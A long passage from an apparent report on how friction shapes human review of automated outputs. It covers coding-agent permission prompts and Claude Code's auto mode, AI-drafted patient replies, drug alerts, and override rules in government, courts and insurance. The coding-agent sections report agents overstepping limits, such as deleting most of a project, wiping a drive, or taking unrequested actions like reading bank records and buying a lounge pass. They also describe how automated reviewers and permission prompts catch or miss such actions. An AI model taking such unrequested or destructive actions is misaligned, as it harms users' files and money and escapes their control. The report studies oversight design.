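The most important limitation for judging the effect of friction is that no condition varied the effort of refusing. Testers may have approved dangerous commands because they didn't read them, read them but didn't understand them, or had doubts but didn't want to hold up the task. A better button for refusing would help only the testers who had doubts. A follow-up could tell some testers that the agent will look for a safer method whenever they refuse, and require others to write an alternative command.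 If both groups still stopped about 14% of dangerous commands, the effort of refusing would be unlikely to explain why they approved the rest.

Making refusal easy seems feasible, because agents can often continue without help. In the OpenAI snapshot, Codex found a safer alternative after four of the seven refusals and had to ask the user about the other three.

### When people turn the prompts off

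Someone who has switched off approval prompts approves dangerous actions without seeing them or clicking anything. Human review may fail this way more often than through careless clicks on "yes".

Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub. The reports covered 13 products, with 97 about Claude Code and 61 about Codex. Some described serious losses, such as an agent wiping a whole drive, while 83 described a weakness that nobody had yet shown to cause harm.

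Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run automatically. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to judge the action (some reports belong to both groups). For example, `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine command, but approving it lets the agent run any code in that file.

These figures don't show how often automatic approval goes wrong, since people rarely report sessions without problems. Many incidents also had several causes. The AI model's mistakes contributed to 168 and the software around the model to 218, so it would be wrong to blame 105 incidents on users alone. The reports suggest that keeping the prompts switched on would have helped in more cases than improving their wording.

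In one report, a user of Cursor, another coding agent, turned off its deletion protection to clear away duplicate files. Allowing deletion may have been sensible for that job, but the permission stayed in place afterward, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Trębacz and colleagues report similar habits at OpenAI. Some users switch Codex to a mode with no enforced limits, and a "sizable minority" allow every command that begins with `python`. Others approve commands they don't fully understand. The post doesn't give the share of prompts that people approve, so there is no OpenAI figure to compare with the 97%.

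Many people find a way around permission prompts, like the students who copied code from the chat to avoid typing it out.

Companies have tried to make such workarounds less tempting by asking for approval less often. Anthropic reports that a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer in which the agent can act freely, reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. Cursor's *Agent sandboxing* reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often, and notes that prompts are especially burdensome for engineers who switch between several agents. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for a person roughly 200 times less often with automated review than in manual mode.

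These reductions have different starting points, so they can't be used to rank the products. They show that companies can avoid many prompts, but not that users read the remaining ones more carefully. A company could test whether users do by planting the same dangerous command in sessions with many prompts and sessions with few.

Zhong and colleagues propose moving most of the review to the end of the session. Their system keeps the agent's file changes separate until the user commits or discards them, and prompts for permission mid-session only when the agent tries to access something sensitive. This makes mistakes much easier to undo. But the user may have to decide on hundreds of changes at once, which is a form of batch acceptance and could encourage people to commit everything.

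### Rules that users write themselves

Careful rules written before the agent starts work might avoid both constant prompts and blanket approval. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of emails and travel. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks. The other seven, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget or buying a $25 pass to an airport lounge, went beyond what the user had asked for.

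One group approved or refused every action. A second group had an automated reviewer that allowed eight actions and sent the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. The last group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Design | Participants | Average prompts | Unrequested actions approved when prompted | Unrequested actions blocked |
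|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Automated review first | 44 | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| User-written rules | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The difference from automated review was about 15 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them.

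Participants chose "ask", which postpones the decision, for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. The assistant carried out 148 unrequested actions in this group. Participants had approved 133 of them by hand, and the other 15 went through automatically under an "allow" rule. "Never" would have been the ideal rule for private information, since none of the tasks required any, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it.

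The high approval rate may partly reflect which prompts people saw. People who chose "never" for private information, for example, stopped getting prompts about it, and they were probably the most likely to refuse. But this can't explain the whole difference. Even if we count every automatic block as a refusal, the group with rules let through 60% of unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that approved every action.

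The prompts had the same wording in every group and offered the same choice between allowing and refusing, so something other than the effort of clicking must have caused this difference in approval rates. Perhaps people who had written a rule felt they had already been careful, or saw a prompt as a sign that the system was working. Yan's experiment can't show which, because the designs differed in several ways.

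Participants in Yan's study who were asked to approve every action refused about 60% of unrequested actions, whereas the testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but Yan's participants read plain descriptions of what would happen, including the amount of money or the recipient, and answered only 18 prompts. Their answers also depended on the action. In the same group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

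The experiment used a single scripted day with no real money or private data at stake. Yan also recruited extra participants only for the group with rules, although the result was similar among participants recruited earlier. The four categories were broad, and in three of them a single rule had to cover both necessary and unrequested actions. Narrower rules, such as a spending limit, might have led people to make more decisions in advance.

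### Automated review as the default

Anthropic released auto mode, the automated review of actions in Claude Code, as a research preview on March 24, 2026, and made it available to all users on July 10, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). At launch, Claude Code still asked before every file change and shell command by default. From August 14, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team subscriptions started in auto mode. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the manual prompts return.

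Users who had already chosen a different default kept it after the change, though Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that Claude Code could ask them once whether to switch. Customers on Enterprise plans, and those who used Claude through its API or a cloud provider, still had to turn on automated review themselves, but Anthropic planned to make it their default too. On October 22, Anthropic added that automated review would become the default in most Claude apps the following week.

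The new default increases the asymmetry in effort between accepting and overriding. Under manual approval, the agent waited for an answer, and the user could press No before anything happened. In auto mode, the agent goes ahead unless the automated reviewer blocks it, so accepting takes no effort. Overriding takes more effort than before, because the user has to notice the action among many others, interrupt the agent and perhaps repair the damage.

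Anthropic's evidence suggests that harm has nevertheless fallen. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had to opt in to auto mode at the time, so those who did may have differed from other users in skill or in the work they gave the agent. Still, a wider gap in effort between accepting and overriding can plausibly accompany better results when something other than the user's attention catches the mistakes.

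Whether the change is an improvement depends on what the user did before. In its earlier post, Anthropic found that automated review missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. It called this a substantial improvement for people who bypass prompts and "arguably a regression" for people who check each action carefully. But users who had made bypassing their default keep that setting unless they agree to switch, while careful users who had never changed the settings move to auto mode automatically. The change does restore some checking for users with very broad allow-rules, because Claude Code ignores those rules in auto mode. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

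The new default also makes acceptance harder to study. When an action goes ahead without a prompt, there is no click to record, and a user who doesn't intervene could be trusting the agent, not paying attention, or away from the desk. Researchers would have to count how often users interrupt the agent or undo its work instead, ideally after planting errors to see which ones users notice. Switching back to manual approval takes only a keyboard shortcut, so the effort of switching probably keeps few people in auto mode. They may stay because they take the default as Anthropic's recommendation, or because they prefer working without prompts.

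## Clinical software: AI-drafted replies and alert overrides

Hospital record systems can make some software outputs easy to accept and others hard to override. A doctor may find a complete draft reply beside a patient's message, and later get a warning that blocks a prescription until she phones the pharmacy. Language models write the replies, while the warnings usually follow fixed rules, such as one against combining two particular drugs.

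### How a draft becomes a reply

Many hospitals let patients message their doctors through an online portal. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Dutch academic hospital added AI-drafted replies to its record system, made by Epic. One language model sorted each message as general, results, medications or paperwork. Another then drafted a reply using the message and selected parts of the patient's chart, such as allergies and future appointments.

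The clinician saw the message and the AI-drafted reply together and chose to start from the draft or from a blank reply. She couldn't send the draft straight from that screen because the hospital wanted her to review it first. At NYU Langone Health, clinicians could also skip both options and reply in their usual window, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*.

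Choosing a blank reply is about as easy as choosing the AI draft, but a clinician who starts from blank then has to type the whole answer, while one who chooses the draft could send it after a glance. Even if a compulsory review step makes clinicians open the draft, they can still send it without reading it.

### Errors that physicians left in

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians catch mistakes in such drafts. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians each handled 18 patient messages with AI drafts in a simulated inbox. Four of the 18 drafts contained factual inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions.

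The 20 physicians missed about two thirds of the four flawed drafts on average, and only one physician dealt with all four. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited, which presumably means that seven to nine physicians sent each draft without changes.

But 13 to 15 physicians failed to fix each error, so at least four must have edited the draft and still left the error in. They had already opened the text and typed, so the effort of operating the interface doesn't explain their mistake. They probably didn't notice the error or didn't check the fact.

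Trust may have contributed, since 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. The study can't separate trust from effort, because it varied neither. Every message also came with a draft, so we don't know how often the same physicians would have left out something important when writing alone. They may also have been less careful than usual because no patient could be harmed in a simulation.

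### Clinicians ignore most drafts in live use

Clinicians seem much less willing to use AI drafts in real inboxes. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, Mandal and colleagues (2025) analysed the records of 75 health professionals at NYU Langone and found that they used the draft 19.4% of the time. A study by Garcia and colleagues found a rate of about 20% at Stanford, according to HealthDay's *AI-Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages Are Feasible, Usable* (2024).

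Clinicians in the Dutch study started from the draft much more often, but usually kept almost none of it. Over 16 weeks, 100 clinicians sent 919 replies and started from the draft in 58% of them. Only 227 replies, about a quarter of the total, shared at least 10% of their words with the draft by the study's measure. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suspect that some clinicians opened the draft when they had meant to start with a blank page.

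These low rates don't contradict the simulation. A clinician can tell at a glance that a draft is too long or answers the wrong question, and she can discard it without checking any facts. An error in an otherwise suitable draft is much harder to spot. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI drafts, found that clinicians in live pilots nearly always needed to edit drafts before sending them, but the simulation shows that an edited draft can still contain an important error.

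The interface can't explain much of the variation in use either. All the Dutch specialties had the same screen and the same instructions to the model, yet oncologists started from the draft in 21% of replies and ear, nose and throat specialists in 93%. The messages and the clinicians' habits probably differed.

### Less typing, more reading

The Dutch researchers used the system's logs to measure how long clinicians spent before and after they started to reply. The table gives medians in seconds, so the first two columns don't add up to the third.

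| How the clinician replied | Before starting | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| From the draft, keeping less than 10% | 54 | 100 | 171 |
| From the draft, keeping 10% or more | 53 | 74 | 153 |

Clinicians who kept a good part of the draft spent 14 fewer seconds writing than those who started from a blank reply, but took 19 seconds longer to begin, mostly because they had a draft to read. The difference in total time was not statistically significant.

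Clinicians who discarded most of the draft took 18 seconds longer in total than those who kept more of it, which gives a rough idea of the extra time overriding takes. If a wrong reply later took up five minutes of a clinician's time, rewriting a draft would save her time on average whenever she thought the chance of an error was above 6%. An 18-second gap is unlikely to make many doctors send advice they seriously doubt. But the true gap could be larger, because clinicians presumably kept the drafts that needed the least work, and the times don't include checks they didn't make.

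Clinicians choose when to use a draft, which also distorts estimates of the time saved. At NYU Langone, the median response took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 from scratch, a saving of about 7%. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout* reports that clinicians at Columbia University's medical center answered 29.5% faster when they used the tool, but overall response times rose by 8.6% after it was introduced.

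Both can be true if clinicians use drafts mainly for simple messages that they would have answered quickly anyway, while the other drafts give them more to read. The Columbia researchers attribute part of the overall increase to the duty to review. Tai-Seale and colleagues had a better comparison, following 52 primary care physicians before and after they got the tool, alongside a control group. Their results are consistent with this explanation: reading time rose significantly and reply time didn't change, according to a summary by Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues.

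Some of that reading is wasted, because the NYU system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that never got a reply. One remedy NYU Tandon mentions is to write drafts only for messages that are likely to benefit.

Measuring only time may miss part of what clinicians gain from AI drafts. Garcia and colleagues found no change in the time clinicians spent reading or writing, but scores for burden and burnout fell. A draft may make replying feel easier even if it takes just as long, and it may also lead clinicians to start replies more often. At Columbia, the tool was linked to more after-hours work on messages that arrived outside clinic hours, perhaps because answering one more message in the evening seemed easier. The researchers warn that their data on after-hours work were not robust.

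### What drafts change in the reply

Even error-free drafts can affect what patients read. The Dutch clinicians who kept a good part of the draft sent a median of 54 words, compared with 34 for those who started from scratch. The questions may explain part of the difference, since a clinician may prefer to start from scratch when the answer needs only one line. But the software had drafted 49 words for the messages clinicians answered from scratch, so their own replies were usually shorter than the model's.

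A longer reply isn't necessarily better or worse. Chen and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-4's answers to 100 hypothetical patient queries with six radiation oncologists. They saw a chance to educate patients better, but TechTarget's *Gen AI patient portal messages OK, but need human review* reports that they thought clinicians still needed to add instructions. A patient could therefore get a good explanation of a side effect without learning whether to come in.

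More recent work suggests a similar imbalance. Researchers at Dartmouth compared model-written replies with clinicians' replies, using 146,000 conversations from an American hospital. According to TechTarget's *AI patient portal message may increase clinicians' cognitive burden*, models not adapted to the task offered more diagnoses and treatment plans than clinicians did and rarely asked follow-up questions.

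A missing question is easy to overlook when reviewing a draft. A clinician can find every sentence correct and still not ask how long the patient has had a fever, although she might well have asked if she had written the reply herself. Making text easier to delete wouldn't help, because the problem is an omission.

The Dartmouth team reports that adapting the models reduced editing by 26%. This improves the drafts, so overriding them takes less effort, and it may be more useful than adding a new button. The team has not yet measured how much time clinicians would save.

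### Soft stops and hard stops

An alert interrupts a clinician to warn her about a decision she has already made. She can dismiss a soft stop, sometimes with a single click and sometimes only after picking or typing a reason. A hard stop blocks the order until she changes it or takes a step outside the software, such as calling the pharmacy.

Accepting a soft stop can take more work than overriding it. A doctor can override a warning about an interaction between two drugs with one click, but to follow it she has to find another drug, work out the dose and place a new order. The cost gap is then negative, so the cost model would predict many overrides even if the warnings were good.

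Override rates are high. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, cites rates of 49% to 96% for drug-interaction alerts across health systems, with a median of 87%. But effort is only one possible reason. The review also describes a medical center where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which were later found to be clinically insignificant. A doctor who overrode all of those and no others would have had a 92% override rate without making a mistake. The center withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts.

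*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians who get used to dismissing false alarms can overlook alerts that could prevent harm. Programmers seem to grow careless in a similar way after dozens of permission prompts. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* lists low relevance, poor visual design and inconsistent drug databases among the reasons for high override rates.

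Clinicians override far fewer alerts when the warning is specific to the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. The rate was 60% for patients with a previous prescription or record of such a painkiller and, based on the study's counts, about 4% for everyone else. A doctor may reasonably think a patient who has tolerated a drug before can take it again. Unless clinicians saw different screens for the two groups, the effort of clicking can't explain such a large difference.

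Requiring a reason makes overriding harder, as it does for officials in some public offices. In prescribing, it might only offset the extra work of changing the order. The requirement also applies to false alarms, so a doctor who spent ten seconds explaining each of the 44 or so insignificant alerts at the center above would lose about seven minutes per admission.

Prescriptions are changed more often when alerts are harder to override. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that at a specialist hospital, reminders stopped 1% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54% and mandatory alerts 97%. Friction may not explain all of this difference, because the levels also covered different kinds of problem, and doctors might have heeded the most serious alerts more often even if they had been easy to dismiss.

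### The trial of a nearly hard stop

A randomised trial avoids that difficulty, because chance decides who gets the stronger alert. Because prescribers responded weakly to ordinary warnings, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that prescribers had to answer, in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*. In another trial published that year, Strom's group tested a stronger alert, a nearly hard stop.

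The alert appeared when a clinician ordered warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that raises the risk of bleeding. The clinician had to call the pharmacy to continue with the order, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*.

The friction had a large effect. Penn Medicine, the university health system where the trial took place, reports that 342 of about 8,826 prescriptions for the two drugs triggered alerts. Clinicians in the intervention group gave the desired response, not reordering the drug within ten minutes, to 57.2% of their alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group.

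After six months, the university's ethics board stopped the trial because four patients in the intervention group had received necessary treatment late. Two had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, but none were harmed.

The four delays amount to at least one for every 86 alerts. To decide whether the stop was worth having, the hospital would have had to compare the delays with the number of bleeds the stop prevented, which a count of abandoned orders doesn't provide. The desired response measures whether clinicians accepted the alert, not whether they were right to, so it counts a dropped order as a success even if the patient needed both drugs.

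The trial tested rule-based software. The alert responded in the same way to every patient who was due to receive a particular pair of drugs. It didn't write an answer or estimate each patient's risk of bleeding. The trial shows that friction can make clinicians follow a fixed rule much more often, including in cases that the rule doesn't fit.

### Where the effort belongs

The trial and the simulated inbox suggest that effort helps most when it goes into checking a specific fact that is likely to be wrong and dangerous if it is. The phone call made overriding take more effort, so it delayed some good orders along with the bad ones. The physicians with the flawed drafts could review them, but nothing directed them to the sentence that needed attention.

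For alerts, this is an argument for reserving hard stops for the few drug combinations that patients almost never need. A hard stop also does much less harm if a clinician with a good reason to override it can reach the pharmacist at once rather than after an hour's wait.

The best place for effort on drafts probably depends on the subject of the message. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues of how physicians change drafts. Messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each, but scheduling edits took the most time in total because they were so frequent.

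A hospital could try to remove much of the scheduling work by giving the model better access to the calendar. Clinical interpretation needs the physician's attention more. A draft about a blood test might, for example, leave the conclusion blank, so that the physician would have to look at the result and fill it in before sending the reply. This is somewhat like the question about assumptions that made people more careful with AI plans. It would need testing, since she might just type "normal" every time.

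A general lock on the Send button is a weaker safeguard. According to TechTarget's *What patients want in AI-drafted patient portal messages*, researchers interviewed 40 patients, and nearly all wanted a clinician to review AI drafts. The researchers then recommended software that prevents clinicians from sending unreviewed messages. This would stop accidental sending, but software can more easily record that a message was open than that someone checked it.

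Override rates for alerts are a poor guide to what clinicians will do with drafts. A doctor who overrides an alert carries on with her own decision, often with one click, while a doctor who overrides a draft has to write something else. An alert also names the suspected problem, whereas the errors in a draft are worded as confidently as the rest of it. And many alerts are false alarms, so a high override rate may reflect good judgement about bad warnings. The median override rate of 87% therefore doesn't show that clinicians will catch most flawed drafts, and the physicians in the simulated inbox missed about two thirds of them.

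## Offices, courts and firms where overriding must be justified

Some organisations let staff accept a recommendation by pressing a button but ask them to write a reason if they reject it. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has built this rule into a tool that suggests which immigration cases its staff should act on next.

### The Home Office's list of cases

The tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), searches immigration records using "business rules", each of which includes or excludes people who meet certain conditions and recommends an action for those who remain. Managers can narrow the results, which appear in order of priority. A member of staff then accepts a recommendation if the action is appropriate and otherwise rejects it. The Home Office gave this account to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of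 information in Britain, and the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) reproduces it. According to the Home Office, IPIC isn't trained on data, so it is more like the fixed rules behind drug alerts than a language model.

The campaign group Privacy International spent a year requesting documents about IPIC before the Home Office released some of its training material. From these documents, Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* identifies two differences between the choices:

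- Officials have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance.
- Officials can change a rejected recommendation for longer than an accepted one.

The explanation adds work to every rejection, as the override form did in the benefits office. Privacy International treats the second difference, the shorter window, as another push towards accepting, but an official who thinks ahead might hesitate to accept, since a choice that soon becomes final deserves more care. This difference matters most after a mistake. If an official accepts a recommendation and later learns that the migrant's file contained someone else's immigration status, the acceptance is harder to undo once the window has closed. How much harder depends on the two time limits, which the analysis doesn't give.

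The Home Office replied that it has no targets for how many recommendations staff accept or reject, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones, and that accepting a recommendation doesn't carry out the action, because someone still has to enter it in the main casework system. The ICO accepted this explanation.

A lack of targets for acceptances doesn't rule out pressure to accept, because an office can still expect each official to get through a certain number of cases, which would discourage anything slow. Privacy International refers to "punishing targets and casework backlogs", and that description and the claim that there are no targets for acceptances could both be accurate. Encouraging officials to reject outputs is also weak protection if the screen requires extra writing each time they do.

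The extra step after accepting is a better reply, because accepting then takes more than a click. An official who accepts has to enter the action in another system, and somebody then has to carry it out. An official who rejects writes an explanation and may then be finished with the case, so accepting could even take more work. But entering an action doesn't require anyone to reconsider it, and it probably counts as progress on the case, whereas explaining a rejection may look like lost time. To compare the burdens of accepting and rejecting properly, researchers would have to follow both choices to the end and find out which work officials get credit for.

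The two sides also disagree about what IPIC recommends. Privacy International found references in the training material to the EU Settlement Scheme, conditions of immigration bail and "returns", meaning deportations. The Home Office says IPIC recommends only which case a caseworker should take up next, not whether to grant an application or bail. The ICO again sided with the Home Office, but it was ruling on whether the Home Office could keep parts of the documents secret, and it didn't test how officials use the tool.

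This disagreement affects how much a careless acceptance matters. If IPIC only sorts a queue, a bad recommendation may waste an hour of a caseworker's time. If officials treat the recommendation as a reason to act against someone, it could contribute to a wrongful detention. Privacy International notes that Home Office records have listed thousands of people with incorrect names, photographs or immigration status, so officials have errors to look for.

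On 18 August 2025 Privacy International asked the ICO to examine the tool itself. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) argues that inconsistent guidance and "design nudges" lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. It claims that human review is so limited that some decisions may count as fully automated under data-protection law.

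The complaint also covers the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which recommends whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that the tool uses an automated "harm score" to set the minimum time a person stays tagged. Officials used it in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, or about 21 a day. How heavy that workload was depends on how many officials shared it.

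Privacy International wants the ICO to order the Home Office to stop using personal data in both tools for immigration enforcement. According to Computer Weekly, the ICO is investigating. As of 30 May 2026, Privacy International's page about the complaint listed no outcome. An earlier complaint from the group led the ICO to take action against the Home Office over GPS tagging, but that case concerned how intrusive it is to track people, and the ICO didn't have to decide whether a screen discouraged officials from disagreeing.

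The documents provide good evidence that IPIC makes rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it at the moment of choice, but much less evidence that this changes what officials do. Privacy International's 2024 analysis gives no acceptance rate, and even a high rate could mean that the rules usually pick suitable cases. Poland's job centres did publish an acceptance rate, and it was extreme.

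### Polish clerks who almost never disagreed

In 2014 Poland began sorting unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. A clerk at the job centre interviewed each person and entered the answers into a computer. The computer calculated the profile from two scores, one for how far the person was from the labour market and one for how ready they were to work. People in the first profile needed little help. Those in the third were furthest from finding work, and the job centre could offer them only limited support.

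The clerk could change the result, but official figures showed that clerks did so in only 0.58% of cases. Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz (2015) studied the system in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, a report for the digital-rights group Panoptykon. Niklas later said that clerks rarely changed results because they lacked time to consider the details, feared repercussions from their supervisors, and believed that the process was objective.

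All three reasons are separate from the effort of operating the screen. Lack of time would make checking harder even if clerks could change a profile with one click. Fear of supervisors is a fear of being blamed. Belief in the computer's objectivity is a form of trust that would keep clerks from changing profiles however easy it was. These explanations come from people who knew the system, and nobody varied one while keeping the others fixed, so their relative strength is unknown.

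The figure may also understate the clerks' influence, because they entered the answers the computer used to calculate the profile. A clerk who thought someone deserved more help might interpret a doubtful answer generously, and the records would then show an accepted profile. Programmers who permanently allow a command similarly disappear from the approval records, although they are avoiding the decision and the clerk would be making one.

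Whether clerks changed too few profiles depends on how many were wrong. If 5% were wrong, clerks who changed 0.58% could have corrected at most about one wrong profile in nine. If only 0.5% were wrong, the same rate would look reasonable. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 for a different reason, that the law itself had to specify the personal data used for profiling. The government abandoned the system the following year.

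### Kentucky judges who disagreed most of the time

Judges often departed from the recommendation under Kentucky's bail reform, even though they had to give a reason. A 2011 law required them to consider a score that predicted whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. For defendants with low or moderate scores, the default became release without payment, and a judge had to give a reason for imposing a money bond.

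In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) examined the results. If judges had followed the recommendations, about 90% of defendants would have been released immediately without paying, but fewer than a third were released that way when a judge first set bail. The law increased releases only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their earlier habits.

Giving a reason seems to have taken little effort, since a few words about the danger of flight or reoffending could be enough. Judges also had much to lose by accepting. A judge may face angry headlines if a released defendant commits a violent crime, and Kentucky's judges have to win elections, but they rarely hear about it when they set bail too high for a harmless defendant. The extra effort of overriding was tiny compared with the loss a judge expected from a bad release, so the cost model would predict frequent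 overriding.

The effect faded even though the duty to give reasons stayed in force. If the effort of giving reasons had been the main influence, judges should have kept following the recommendations at roughly the same rate. The law may have mainly drawn their attention to the scores for a while, or judges may have learned which phrases would satisfy the requirement, just as some students in the written-reasons experiment settled on a stock phrase.

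Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023) found a stronger effect in a narrower group. Only some Kentucky cases came with a recommendation of leniency, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the information in the score. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by about 40%. This is a relative increase in borderline cases only, so it is compatible with Stevenson's small overall change.

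Albright thinks the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could point out that the official tool had recommended release. On this account, judges followed the recommendation because they would be blamed less for a bad outcome if they accepted it, and about as much as before if they overrode it. The results are consistent with this account but don't prove it, because judges in the same cases also had to give a reason for overriding. A state could measure how much each contributed by removing that duty and keeping the recommendation.

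Judges applied overrides unevenly despite the duty to justify them. In an earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that judges departed from the default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate scores. Judges can satisfy the requirement with a short phrase, so they don't have to explain why one defendant should pay bail and another with the same score should not.

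The Polish clerks had supervisors to worry about and little time, and they seldom saw what became of a person with the wrong profile. The Kentucky judges, by contrast, were independent and had more to fear from following the tool than from departing from it. Neither group's behaviour would be easy to predict from the number of clicks or words an override required.

### Doctors who signed denials in batches

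The American health insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX to flag claims for tests and procedures that weren't on a list Cigna considered acceptable for the diagnosis. Accepting the system's output meant refusing to pay, and a company doctor had to sign off the denials. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) reported that doctors could do this in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to deny 50 claims.

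Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month. At five minutes each, those 60,000 claims would have taken 5,000 hours, or a month of full-time work for about 30 doctors.

Overriding a denial took far more effort than accepting one. To override it, a doctor would have had to pick the claim out of the batch, open the patient's file and read it. Batch acceptance let doctors skip those steps for dozens of patients at once. But the batch button may have been a result of the workload as much as a cause of the denials. Cigna designed a process that gave a few doctors tens of thousands of claims, and separate buttons would have slowed the work without giving anyone time to read the files. Even at ten seconds per claim, a doctor would have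 needed 167 hours to get through 60,000 claims, which is about a month of full-time work.

A later ProPublica article by Rucker and Armstrong (2024) has more direct evidence of pressure to work fast, although from another part of Cigna's reviews. Debby Day, a former Cigna doctor, said that the company tracked how quickly its doctors handled cases, and that some colleagues met their numbers by approving nurses' draft denials without checking them. That step involved no software recommendation, so her account suggests that people will also approve a human's draft unchecked when managers track their speed.

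Fear of blame probably mattered less, because few mistakes came back to the doctor who made them. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX denial. If that estimate was right, and patients with wrongful denials appealed no more often than others, the company would never hear about 19 of every 20 wrongful denials, and the patients would pay those bills themselves.

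Cigna objected to ProPublica's account, saying that PXDX was a simple tool for matching codes and that the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. The timing affects how much harm was done, since a patient with an unexpected bill has still had the test, but it doesn't show whether the doctors reviewed anything. A doctor's signature implied a medical judgement, and an average of 1.2 seconds is too short to make one.

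### What happens when people do override

Three large studies of real decisions suggest that people often override badly, so an employer may have a good reason to make overriding harder.

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs, such as data entry and call-centre work. The firms had begun using an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers saw the ratings but could still hire anyone they liked. Because the firms introduced the test at different times in different workplaces, the researchers could compare hires made with and without it.

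People hired with the help of the test stayed in their jobs about 15% longer, a substantial improvement because short stays were a major cost for these firms. Hoffman and colleagues then counted exceptions, in which a manager hired a yellow applicant while passing over a green one. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If they had made those exceptions because they knew something useful about the applicants, their hires should have stayed at least as long as other managers' hires.

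Hoffman and colleagues allowed for the possibility that these managers had worse applicants to choose from. They adjusted for differences in the pool, and also compared green applicants whom a manager had first passed over but later hired with the yellow applicants hired ahead of them. The green applicants stayed longer. Managers also didn't seem to be giving up long service for higher productivity, since in the firms that measured output, workers hired by managers who made many exceptions didn't produce more per hour.

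Judges are harder to evaluate, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) addressed this problem by studying a city where courts assigned cases to bail judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. The most lenient judges released many people whom others would have jailed, and the researchers used these cases to help estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

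They could then compare each judge with the algorithm at the same overall release rate. A judge who releases 70% of defendants, for example, is compared with an algorithm that releases the 70% it rates safest, so the judge can't do better merely by jailing more people. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices.

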